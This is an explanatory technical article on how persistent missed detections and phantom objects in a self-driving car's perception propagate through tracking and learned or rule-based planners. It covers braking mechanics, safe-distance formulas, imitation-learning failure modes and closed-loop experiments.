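# Persistent missed detections and phantom objects ahead of a self-driving car, and how learned driving policies fail on them

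## The two errors and the system in which they occur

A self-driving car acts on an estimate of its surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) supply raw data. Software turns the data into a description of the scene, a step called perception, then plans a path and speed and controls the pedals and steering. Perception can be wrong about whether an object exists in two ways. A *missed detection*, or false negative, is a real object that perception does not report. A *phantom object*, or false positive, is a reported object that does not exist. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) links such errors to needless braking and, more seriously, to a failure to react to real hazards. Both errors are worst when they persist and when they occur in the lane ahead of the *ego vehicle*, the car whose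 driving system is under study.

### From sensor to brake

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has the classical chain of parts. In its *Perception component design*, the first part after the sensors is a *detector*, usually a neural network, which outputs boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes the usual method. A classifier scores many overlapping regions of the scene by how likely each is to contain an object, and a second step keeps only the best-scoring region wherever several overlap.

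Each box has a numerical *confidence score*, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Vassilev and colleagues set theirs at 0.20 when they tested stop-sign detectors. A lower threshold catches more faint objects but lets in more phantoms, and a higher one does the reverse. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Driving Through Ghosts* that safe systems typically accept extra phantoms in order to miss fewer objects. No threshold eliminates both errors, because real objects score lower when they are far away or partly hidden. Threshold filtering fails in those cases, according to *RobMOT* (2024).

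The *tracker* then links detections over time into tracks, gives each track an identity and estimates its velocity. It also keeps a track for a short time after detections stop. Some trackers also wait before reporting a new object. By default, Autoware's radar tracker publishes an object only after three measurements, which removes most one-frame phantoms.

The *planner*, or *driving policy*, turns the description of the scene into a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and speed. Autoware's *Planning component design* specifies a trajectory that usually covers ten seconds, with a point every tenth of a second. A controller then converts the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands, as the control module does in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

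Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, compress all this into one line. Let W be the set of real objects, E the error and DP the driving policy. The car's response is then

R = DP(W + E).

The plus sign is loose notation, since E can delete or invent objects as well as shift them. The policy receives only the sum and cannot access W separately. Many later experiments use a *perception error model*, which takes the true scene W and outputs what a given detector might have reported, including its errors.

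### One stopped car, followed through the chain

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and a car is stopped ahead in its lane. If the system works correctly, the detector reports a box with a high score, the tracker assigns it an identity and a speed of zero, the planner produces a trajectory that ends behind the car, and the controller brakes.

If the detector loses the stopped car for two seconds, perhaps because low sun pushes its score below the threshold, the plan does not change at first because the tracker carries the old track forward. In Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the track expires after one second by default, and for about another second the planner's object list shows a free lane. The planner normally returns to cruising speed when the lane is free, so the self-driving car releases the brake and may accelerate. By the time the detector finds the stopped car again,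 the gap has shrunk by up to 28 metres, and the tracker has to open a new track and estimate the stopped car's speed again.

This kind of miss, in which perception temporarily stops reporting an object, is called a *dropout*. The planner may still receive some evidence of the object during a dropout. Autoware, for example, also sends the planner unclassified lidar obstacle points for emergency stops, and these do not depend on the detector recognising a car.

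In the final case, the road is empty, with no stopped car, but the detector scores some fixed roadside feature, seen from a particular angle, above the threshold. The tracker confirms it, and the planner receives the same entry as it did for the real car, a box with zero speed in the ego lane. Braking is the correct response to that input. Drivers call this phantom braking, and Tesla owners frequently complain about it. If the phantom is still there once the car has stopped, the car may not start again. Autoware has a rule that keeps a stationary vehicle in place while an obstacle is near, and a phantom could trigger it just as a pedestrian could.

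Two seconds is a long time for a detection error. Detectors constantly drop or add a box for a single frame, and trackers smooth over most of these errors. A *long-lasting error* is one that lasts longer than the tracker's memory or takes up much of the time available to brake. If misses were independent from frame to frame, such errors would be extremely rare. A detector that runs ten times a second and misses a car in 10 per cent of frames would miss it for two seconds, or twenty frames in a row, with a probability of 0.1 to the power of 20.

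Standard tracking mathematics assumes that detection errors are independent from one moment to the next, and Motro and Ghosh argue that this assumption is unrealistic. A learned detector tends to repeat its mistake when the input hardly changes, so if it misses a car now, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Phantoms persist for the same reason, since most arise from stationary features of a place.

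Piazzoni and colleagues describe two further kinds of error: a wrong class, such as a cyclist reported as a pedestrian, and wrong parameters, such as position or size. These can cause crashes too, but a car reported two metres too far away is still in the list of detected objects, so the planner can still brake for it.

### Written rules and learned planners

In a rule-based planner, programmers specify the car's reactions in code. Autoware's default stack has separate modules for stopping for an obstacle on the path, following the vehicle ahead, and slowing down beside an obstacle near the path. An engineer can read the code and work out what will happen when an object disappears from the list.

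A learned planner is a trained model, such as the Diffusion Planner that Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* offers as an alternative to rule-based planning. Its inputs are the tracked objects, the map, the route, the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's state. According to Autoware, the advantage is that a model can learn to merge and give way from human driving data, so programmers don't have to write each case by hand.

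The usual training method is *imitation learning*, also called behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert driver. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, trained a planner this way on about 500,000 samples from the driving simulator CARLA, with a rule-based program as the expert. The planner takes as input a list of boxes, the road layout, the route and the speed limit. It outputs a set of points along the path and a second set of points in time, which determines the speed.

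The boxes came from the simulator's own record of the scene, so the planner trained on practically perfect perception and never saw how to handle a car disappearing from the input. Its response then depends on what it learned from correct scenes, which may differ from the rule a person would have written. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested what the planner had learned by editing a roadworks scene by hand. When they removed the cones behind the warning sign, the planned path no longer avoided the sign. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane, the plan still swerved as if the site were in the ego lane. The planner was reacting to the cones rather than to whether something blocked the way. These single edited scenes show that the failure occurs, but they don't measure how often.

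Training on real detector output is not a simple fix because, as Bühler and colleagues note, the expert's actions may then contradict the perceived scene. The training data will show braking on a seemingly empty road if the expert brakes for a car that the detector missed, and driving on in a seemingly blocked lane if the expert drives through a phantom.

### Why the lane directly ahead

Most objects around a car have no effect on what it does next. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured this for PlanT 2.0 by deleting objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recomputing the plan. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds are this high because shuffling the order of the objects in the list, which should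 change nothing, also shifted the plan, though by no more than these amounts in 99 per cent of cases.

On straight roads with one lane in each direction, no scene contained more than one relevant object. This fits the expectation that only the object directly ahead matters there. The ego vehicle has no second lane to move into, so an error about that object directly affects its speed. The result is partly due to training, because PlanT 2.0 copies an expert whose speed depends on the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. Even that object is often irrelevant, for instance when it is pulling away.

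Errors to the side of the car can be harmless even when they are large. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives an example in which a phantom vehicle appeared on each side of the car, but the planned behaviour hardly changed because the car was going straight on. Errors to the side can matter at junctions and on wider roads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show one case in which a vehicle crossing the car's path mattered and the one directly ahead did not, and another in which two slow vehicles side by side both mattered because together they blocked the road. Errors in the lane ahead therefore change the driving most reliably, but errors elsewhere can change it too.

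### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop test*, the planner's choices do not change its next input. Deleting an object and recomputing a single plan is one such test. More commonly, the tester feeds the planner a recorded drive and scores each plan by its distance from the recorded driver's route. In a *closed-loop test*, the plan is carried out, in simulation or on a road, and each action changes the next input. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) builds such a loop from real recordings. Its simulator renders camera images from the ego vehicle's current position, the driving model plans, a controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, a vehicle model moves the car, and the cycle repeats.

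Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ greatly when an error is long-lasting. At ten frames a second, an open-loop replay of the two-second dropout produces up to twenty bad plans, each starting from the position and speed that the recorded driver had reached by braking properly. In closed loop, every bad plan leaves the ego vehicle closer to the missed object and moving faster than it should be, and the next plan starts from there.

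Some tests are only partly closed-loop. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), the ego vehicle moves according to its own plans while the other vehicles follow fixed tracks. The results differed very little from those of a full closed loop in the paper's tasks, which involved little interaction. The simplification should make no difference when the obstacle is a parked car.

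### Models without an object list

PlanT 2.0 and the Diffusion Planner are *object-list planners*, so for them a missed detection is an entry absent from the list, and a phantom is a false entry. *End-to-end* models take sensor data and output a plan, and their parts are trained together. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts them with modular systems, in which separate components pass boxes and trajectories to one another. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that many end-to-end models still keep structured representations inside, such as object queries (internal slots that each stand for one possible object) or maps of occupied space.

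Where a model outputs detections as well as a plan, one can call an object missed if it is absent from the detections, but the plan may not follow them. Ljungbergh and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle in the ego lane and ran two leading models of the time, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop without inserting any perception error. At 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected the vehicle 97 per cent of the time and VAD always did. When the car followed the models' raw plans, it still crashed in 87.8 per cent of runs with UniAD and 96.2 per cent with VAD. A crude rule that braked for any detected object within two seconds' travel crashed in 9.6 per cent of runs with UniAD's detections and 6.0 per cent with VAD's. Adding a step that pushed the plan away from predicted obstacles cut the models' own crash rates to about a third.

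So we need a second definition, based on the plan, in which an object is missed if removing it from the sensor data does not change the plan when it should. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to six learned policies by erasing pedestrians from real camera images. It examines 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. Restoring the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of them (1.9 per cent).

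The test was open-loop and covered individual moments, not a lasting error. Most cases assigned an invented speed of 4 or 8 m/s to scenes in which the car had mostly been standing still. That mismatch could have made the models perform worse, but the count was no better at the recorded speeds, at one case in 53. The usual open-loop score, the average distance from the recorded route, did not reveal the problem, since erasing the pedestrian changed it by at most 0.07 metres.

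Some newer models write out a reason before they plan, which gives researchers another way to examine them. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that erases the object named in the reason, runs the model again and checks whether the reason, the plan or both have changed.

Phantoms are harder to identify without an object list. The natural definition is a plan that brakes or swerves as if for an obstacle when the sensor data contain none, but ruling out every other cause of braking takes some work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes another approach, adding a pedestrian or a stop sign to the front camera image while keeping all other inputs fixed. Strictly, this tests the response to a visible object rather than a phantom, since the model would be right to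 brake for what is in the image.

### What detector scores count

The standard measures of a detector don't account for these consequences. To compute *average precision*, an evaluator matches reported boxes to real objects, works out precision (the share of reports that are real) at rising levels of recall (the share of real objects reported), and averages the results. The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS), named after a widely used set of recorded city drives, combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Neither measure includes what the car does after an error, so twenty misses scattered among distant parked cars can lower either score as much as twenty in a row on the car ahead. In closed-loop simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, Apollo's hand-engineered planner had to follow another vehicle through gaps in detection averaging up to ten seconds. Collision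 avoidance stopped improving once perception reported the vehicle in about 75 per cent of frames, and the length of the gaps mattered much more. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* uses a variant of NDS, NDS-t, that penalises consecutive misses. Even a perfect count of misses would not have revealed UniAD's failure, because it ran into the stationary vehicle although its NDS was practically the same on the simulator's images (0.489) as on real ones (0.490).

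## Why duration and position decide the harm

Detector scores count all misses alike, but basic mechanics shows how unequal they are. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at speed v, and the car drops out of the planner's object list at distance d. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for the whole dropout, which lasts T seconds, it covers vT metres, and d − vT metres remain when the car returns to the list. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting the two distances equal gives the braking that the ego vehicle now needs:

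a = v²/(2(d − vT)).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 60 metres from a stopped car, the ego vehicle needs to brake at 3.3 m/s² if there is no dropout, which is firm but ordinary braking. The required braking rises to 5.0 m/s² after a one-second dropout, 6.7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, and 10 m/s² after two seconds, which is more than most tyres can provide. After three seconds, the ego vehicle has reached the stopped car. The table gives the braking needed from 20 m/s, in m/s², for three distances.

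| Length of dropout | Car lost at 120 m | Car lost at 60 m | Car lost at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 s | 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 1 s | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 s | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 2 s | 2.5 | 10 | collision |

A two-second dropout has almost no effect on the passengers when the object is 120 metres ahead, but it causes a crash at 40 metres. The harm also grows faster the longer the dropout lasts. At 60 metres, the first half second adds 0.7 m/s² to the braking needed to stop in time, and the fourth adds 3.3 m/s². In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) remark that nobody would notice if perception missed a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead for a tenth of a second.

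The formula understates the braking needed because it ignores any acceleration while the lane appears clear. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² during the two-second dropout that starts at 60 metres, it ends the dropout at 22 m/s with 18 metres left and must brake at 13.4 m/s² to stop in time.

Position across the road matters too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's own lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is on the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions can be 5 metres apart, so mistaking one for the other can be an error of less than 3.5 per cent of the distance to the vehicle. A small sideways error can therefore have the same effect as a missed detection or a phantom, even though the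 detector found a real vehicle.

### Braking for a phantom

The danger from a phantom object is a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes for something that isn't there, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of ρ seconds. The follower goes through the same speeds as the ego vehicle, ρ seconds late. It spends ρ seconds longer at the original speed, so the gap shrinks by ρ times the speed the ego vehicle lost.

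If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a phantom lasting 0.3 seconds slows the ego vehicle by 1.8 m/s and shortens the gap between the two cars by 2.7 metres. A phantom lasting 3 seconds slows it by 18 m/s and shortens the gap by 27 metres. A driver following one second behind at 20 m/s has only 20 metres, so the longer phantom causes a rear-end collision, while the shorter one is just a nuisance.

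The phantom's position determines how hard the ego vehicle brakes. From 20 m/s, stopping for a box 33 metres ahead takes a deceleration of 6 m/s², but stopping for one 100 metres ahead takes only 2 m/s², and a phantom at that range may well vanish before the car has lost much speed.

A follower who brakes less hard than the ego vehicle needs more room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the shortest safe gap between a rear car at speed v and a front car at speed u:

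d_min = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, α is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking afterwards, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the formula gives a negative value, the safe gap is zero. With equal speeds, equal braking and no acceleration, the safe gap is vρ, or 30 metres at 20 m/s. This matches the result above for a phantom that brings the ego vehicle to a complete stop. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at only 4 m/s², the safe gap grows to 47 metres.

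### Safety-critical misses and ghosts

The formula is part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty of care into rules about distances. In this model, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this definition to define the perception errors that matter. A *safety-critical miss* (they write "safety-critic") is a dangerous situation that the sensing system classifies as safe. A *safety-critical ghost* is a safe situation that the system classifies as dangerous. Missed detections usually cause the misses and phantom objects usually cause the ghosts, but a large enough error in position or speed can cause either. They regard misses as obviously dangerous, and ghosts as dangerous when the car is travelling fast and brakes hard with another car behind it.

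These definitions make harm depend on position. If the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 20 m/s, and we assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the safe gap is about 54 metres. A missed detection at 60 metres isn't safety-critical yet, but it becomes so 0.3 seconds later if it continues. Different parameter values would change the safe gap, and the paper leaves those values to regulators.

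Duration matters only indirectly. Under the rules, once the gap becomes unsafe, the car may continue for the response time before it must brake. A missed detection that ends within that time therefore leaves the guarantee intact, provided the rest of the system can still start braking by the deadline. A response time of half a second is short, because it has to cover both the computer's processing and the brakes' delay.

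Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the probability of a safety-critical mistake to be as low as one in a billion per hour. Testing one system to that standard would take over a billion hours of driving. They instead propose three separately engineered subsystems that decide by majority vote whether the situation is dangerous. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, and any two err together at most c times as often as they would if their errors were independent, the combined system errs with probability at most 6cp². With p at one in 100,000 and c equal to 1, that bound is 0.6 in a billion.

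The weak point is the assumption about c, because if two subsystems always failed together, c would be 1/p and the vote would gain nothing. The paper argues that different sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. This is plausible for different sensors at one moment, but it doesn't establish how one detector's errors are related over time.

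### The same error rate, in long and short runs

The detector in the earlier example runs ten times a second and misses the car ahead in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the car in ten given consecutive frames, or one second, is 10⁻¹⁰. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.1 for the first miss times 0.9 for each of the next nine, or 0.1 × 0.9⁹, which is about 4 per cent.

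A detector with independent misses and one with correlated misses can both miss 10 per cent of frames overall. The correlated detector starts missing less often, after about 1.1 per cent of successful frames, but each run of misses lasts ten frames on average instead of just over one. While the ego vehicle follows another car, the correlated detector fails to detect that car for a second or more about every 26 seconds. The independent detector would do so about once in 35 years of continuous following.

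Both figures are idealised. Real runs depend on distance, lighting and whatever is hiding the object, and a fixed 90 per cent accounts for none of these. But the figures show that the miss rate alone isn't enough to predict how often the ego vehicle will face the situations in the dangerous rows of the table.

### What a tracker can bridge

To fill short gaps in detection, the tracker predicts where each tracked object should be in every frame, usually by assuming constant speed, and looks for a detection nearby. If it finds one, it corrects the track. Otherwise, it passes the prediction to the planner as though the object were still there, which is called *coasting*. If the object stays undetected for too long, the tracker deletes the track. The limit is one second in both *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* and Autoware. If the object is detected again after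 that, the tracker starts a new track.

Coasting is accurate and very useful for a stopped car. In the earlier example of a two-second dropout at 60 metres, coasting keeps the car in the planner's list for the first second, and the planner brakes at 3.3 m/s². The tracker then deletes the track, and the ego vehicle continues at 16.7 m/s for the other second. When the car is detected again, the ego vehicle needs to brake at 5.6 m/s², compared with 10 m/s² without coasting. If the tracker requires three detections before it reports the new track, another 0.2 seconds pass and the required braking rises to 6.4 m/s².

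Coasting does not help with an object the detector has never reported, because there is no track to continue. This applies to a stopped car that comes into view when the vehicle in front changes lanes, and to one the detector fails to recognise at any distance. In such cases the whole delay counts as T.

The tracker's memory can also mislead the planner. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and the detector loses the car ahead just as it starts to brake at 6 m/s². The tracker goes on predicting 20 m/s, so the planner's gap stays at 30 metres. The real gap is 27 metres after one second and 18 metres after two, by which time the car ahead has slowed to 8 m/s. If that car brakes to a stop, the ego vehicle must brake at 3.2 m/s² to avoid hitting it if it responds at once, 4.6 m/s² if it responds after one second, and 8.6 m/s² after two. A longer memory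 would make this worse, and the tracker would also keep reporting cars that had left the lane, turning true tracks into phantoms.

Requiring more consecutive detections before the tracker reports a new object involves a similar trade-off, because it removes phantoms but delays reports of real objects. If a phantom flickers, appearing at some spot in 10 per cent of frames independently each time, requiring three detections in a row cuts the rate to one in a thousand and adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 m/s. If phantoms persist in the way the correlated misses did, three in a row still happen 8 per cent of the time. Cutting the rate of these more harmful phantoms to one in a thousand would take 45 consecutive detections, and the ego vehicle would travel 88 metres before the planner received a report of a real car.

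### What control theory proves about random misses

Control theorists have studied what can be guaranteed when detections come and go at random, including in two 2025 papers by Yan, Zhang and colleagues. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* models time as continuous, while *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* models it in discrete steps. Both describe perception as a *Markov chain*, a process that switches between "detected" and "missed" with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Both add measurement noise, and the second also adds a bounded bias. The controller in both is a linear rule derived mathematically, not learned from data.

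The main result in each paper is a sufficient condition for the expected square of the following error to stay bounded. In the version with time steps, the condition is that each state of perception can be given a measure of "energy" such that the expected energy falls at every step, averaged over whether the next frame is a detection or a miss. The papers also give procedures for finding a controller that satisfies the condition.

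A one-variable case shows why the length of a run of misses matters. If the error grows by a factor g in every missed frame, and a miss is followed by another with probability p, the condition can hold only if pg² is below 1. When misses are independent and occur in 10 per cent of frames, p is 0.1, and this limit allows the error to triple in each missed frame. When p is 0.9, it allows growth of only about 5 per cent, even if the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent.

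A bounded average doesn't prove that the car won't crash, because the average can be larger than the gap to the car ahead, and individual runs can be far worse than the average. A car that holds its speed during a missed detection adds a roughly fixed amount of distance error per frame, so it can pass the one-variable test even with very long dropouts and still hit something.

The simulations were all closed-loop, but they do not closely reproduce the errors discussed here. In the continuous-time paper, the ego vehicle starts 10 metres behind a car moving at 5 m/s and tries to settle 5 metres behind it. The paper compares its new controller with a standard car-following formula, a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. All four kept the gap stable when the lead car was missed about 11 per cent of the time. When it was missed about 43 per cent of the time and its speed varied, the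 three other controllers failed, and there were collisions. The average miss lasted 0.25 seconds in both settings, and the higher rate came from less time between misses. Frequent short misses can therefore do damage too, at least when a controller acts directly on each measurement with no tracker in between.

In the step-based simulation, misses lasted about three 0.01-second steps on average, and the standard car-following formula again failed to settle and entered the collision zone. Neither test includes a long-lasting error. Both also assume that the relative speed of the car ahead remains available during a miss, but a real missed detection usually removes both speed and distance. The designer also has to know the switching probabilities in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive because the probabilities vary with weather, traffic and light.

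### Different roads, identical input

If the detector misses the car ahead, a learned policy that has no memory and plans from an object list gets exactly the same input as on an empty road. So it produces the same plan, or the same distribution over plans if it samples, and no choice of controller can fix this. Bühler and colleagues therefore call missed detections irrecoverable for planners that work from perception's output. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses the same word. An end-to-end model could in principle do better, because the car is still in the pixels even if the model doesn't detect it internally.

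Adding missed detections to the training data doesn't solve this. Suppose one in every thousand apparently empty scenes contains a hidden car, and the expert, who can see it, brakes at 5 m/s². A policy trained to match the average action learns to brake at 0.005 m/s², and one trained to match the typical action learns not to brake at all. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on training robots from better-informed teachers, states more generally that when the student can't tell two states apart, no policy based on the student's observations can match the teacher exactly.

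Copying a teacher can even leave the student with a worse policy than the best one its own senses allow. In an example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a goal lies at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end, but the student can see only a few steps. The student's best policy is to walk to one end and turn round if the goal isn't there. But a student that imitates the teacher learns to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view, because the teacher went each way half the time.

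The counterpart in driving would be an expert who always knows where the other cars are and so never slows down for fear of having missed one. A sensible driver with unreliable eyesight would leave a larger gap, but the expert's recordings contain no examples of that behaviour for a policy to copy.

When the training data contains phantoms, the expert stops for some boxes and drives through others that look the same. The way training measures error determines what the policy learns from these conflicting examples. For example, ten training scenes might each have an identical box 30 metres ahead. In seven, the box is a real car and the expert stops, and in the other three it is a phantom and the expert continues at 10 m/s.

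A policy trained with squared error learns the average of the labels, 3 m/s, which is wrong in all ten scenes. With absolute error, it learns the median. Raising the predicted speed slightly reduces the error for every label above the prediction and increases the error by the same amount for every label below, so the total error is smallest when half the labels lie on each side. Here the median is zero, so the policy stops every time, which is correct for the seven real cars but wrong for the three phantoms.

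If six of the ten boxes had been phantoms, a policy trained with absolute error would choose the median speed, 10 m/s, and drive into the four real cars. Its output switches abruptly from 0 to 10 m/s once phantoms become the majority for a given kind of input. Squared error would give 6 m/s, which is too fast when the car is real and too slow when it is a phantom.

Bühler and colleagues and Codevilla and colleagues both train with absolute error, which Codevilla and colleagues use because it corresponds better to driving performance. But changing the error measure can't enable a policy to tell a phantom from a car. The policy needs an extra input that differs between the two, such as the detector's confidence, which Bühler and colleagues include in their Soft BEV representation.

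### Memory and the habit of copying

During a dropout, a policy with memory could keep braking for a car that was detected half a second earlier, but policies trained by imitation often use their memory for something else.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain why with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a policy can fit the training data well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. *Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. A policy that knows its own past motion has a light of this kind built in, since a car that was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

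Wang and colleagues trained the same network with and without the car's past positions and tested both versions closed-loop in the video game GTA V. The version with the history predicted held-out expert driving better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better, so an open-loop test would have favored it. But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needing more than twice as many interventions. The spread between runs was wide, but this combination of better prediction and worse driving is typical.

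Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identify the usual cause as the previous action, which the policy learns to repeat, and call this the *copycat problem*. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its last action is right in every frame except the one where the light turns green, so its training error is tiny, yet it never drives off. They expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the last action from its inputs, both of which are true of driving.

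To test for copying, they trained policies on six simulated robot tasks with two frames of input, and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks. In the hopping robot task, the prediction error for the policy's actions was about an eighth of that for the expert's. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn.

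A policy can do this from its current speed alone, without a stored history. Codevilla and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy in CARLA on a single camera image plus the car's speed. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They call this the *inertia problem*, and attributed an episode's failure to it if the car stood still for at least the last 8 seconds without trying to use the throttle. The share of such failures rose as they added training data. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the image helped, but some cars still got stuck.

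Chance in training also mattered. Two of the policies differed only in the random seed, but one tended to run into the vehicles ahead while the other stopped too often, even in harmless situations. A single trained policy is therefore weak evidence about how a method responds to a perception error.

None of these experiments inserted a missed or phantom object, so applying their results to such errors is an inference. A policy with inertia might behave well at the start of a dropout if it was already braking, because it tends to continue. If it was cruising when the car ahead disappeared, it would tend to keep cruising for a while after that car was detected again, which adds to T. If a phantom has brought the self-driving car to a stop, inertia could hold it there after the phantom has gone, so the harm would continue after the error ended.

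Removing the shortcut is harder than finding it. Wen and colleagues train the policy against a second network that tries to recover the previous action, and penalise only the information about that action that it doesn't share with the next action. This improved performance in their robot tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct a policy towards the relevant parts of the image. In drone flight, *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a policy denied the last command relied instead on the measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

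*MOON* (2026) studies agents that follow spoken or written directions through buildings and keep a history of images. When such an agent leaves its route, the history makes it slow to change course. Most of this harm remained when the old images were replaced with copies of the current frame, or even with noise, so the content of the memory explains only part of it. The paper's remedy is to clear the history after an alarm. If a driving policy did this while its detector was missing the car ahead, it would delete its only record of that car.

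## Experiments that remove or add objects in the planner's input

The most direct way to test how a missed car affects a driving policy is to delete the car from the policy's input and let the policy keep driving. Piazzoni and colleagues did this with Apollo, bypassing its perception. They took a list of objects from the simulator, used their own error model to remove some at random, and gave the result to Apollo's hand-engineered planner. The tests were closed-loop, with at least 30 runs per setting.

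In the main test, the ego vehicle comes up behind a car driving at 7, 10 or 15 m/s and follows it to a red light. A two-state Markov chain, like those in the control papers by Yan and colleagues, determines when perception reports the car and when it misses it. One setting fixes the share of time the car is detected, and the other fixes how long each state lasts on average, up to ten seconds. The gaps in detection can therefore get longer without changing the detection rate or any score that only counts frames. The length of the gaps mattered more than the rate, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at low detection rates if the gaps stayed short.

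When a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with little or no error in the reported position, so the fault lay in the planner. When a pedestrian walked across the road, noise in the position hardly affected safety. Piazzoni and colleagues then reported this pedestrian correctly in every frame, which would have given a detector a perfect score, but made the tracker lose the pedestrian's identity with some probability, so that the next detection counted as a new object. As that probability approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake. Frequent, brief losses did little harm when the obstacle was already in the ego lane, but they were dangerous when the planner had to predict that someone would enter it.

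A setting with no collisions in 30 runs could still have a true collision rate of nearly 10 per cent, so the trends across settings are more reliable than the result from any single setting.

The journal version, *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023), replaced the hand-made error model with models fitted to the output of Apollo's perception on real recordings. The fitted models never generate phantoms. The paper compared a camera, a lidar and the two combined, again in closed loop with Apollo's planner, and ran each sensor setup 500 times in each scenario. With a pedestrian crossing, the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it could not drive safely because its position errors were so large that the planner did not detect the coming collision. When following a vehicle at 7 m/s, the camera version was safe in only 38.4 per cent of runs. All three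 versions did better with both a vehicle and a pedestrian on the road, because Apollo drove more slowly.

### Emergency braking and cruise control

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested two rule-based controllers with both missed detections and phantoms, in closed loop in an unnamed simulator. The first controller brakes hard when the estimated time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. The second is an adaptive cruise control that keeps at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. They ran six scenarios 120 times each without errors and then repeated the scenarios with errors, but do not report how many runs used each type of error.

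On the highway, losing the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3 per cent of runs. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. This left little time to slow down, because even without the delay the controller waits until 1.2 seconds before impact to brake. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead holds its speed, braking on time avoids a collision at closing speeds of up to 14.4 m/s, but a 0.6-second delay reduces that limit to 7.2 m/s. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the gap fell below one metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent without errors.

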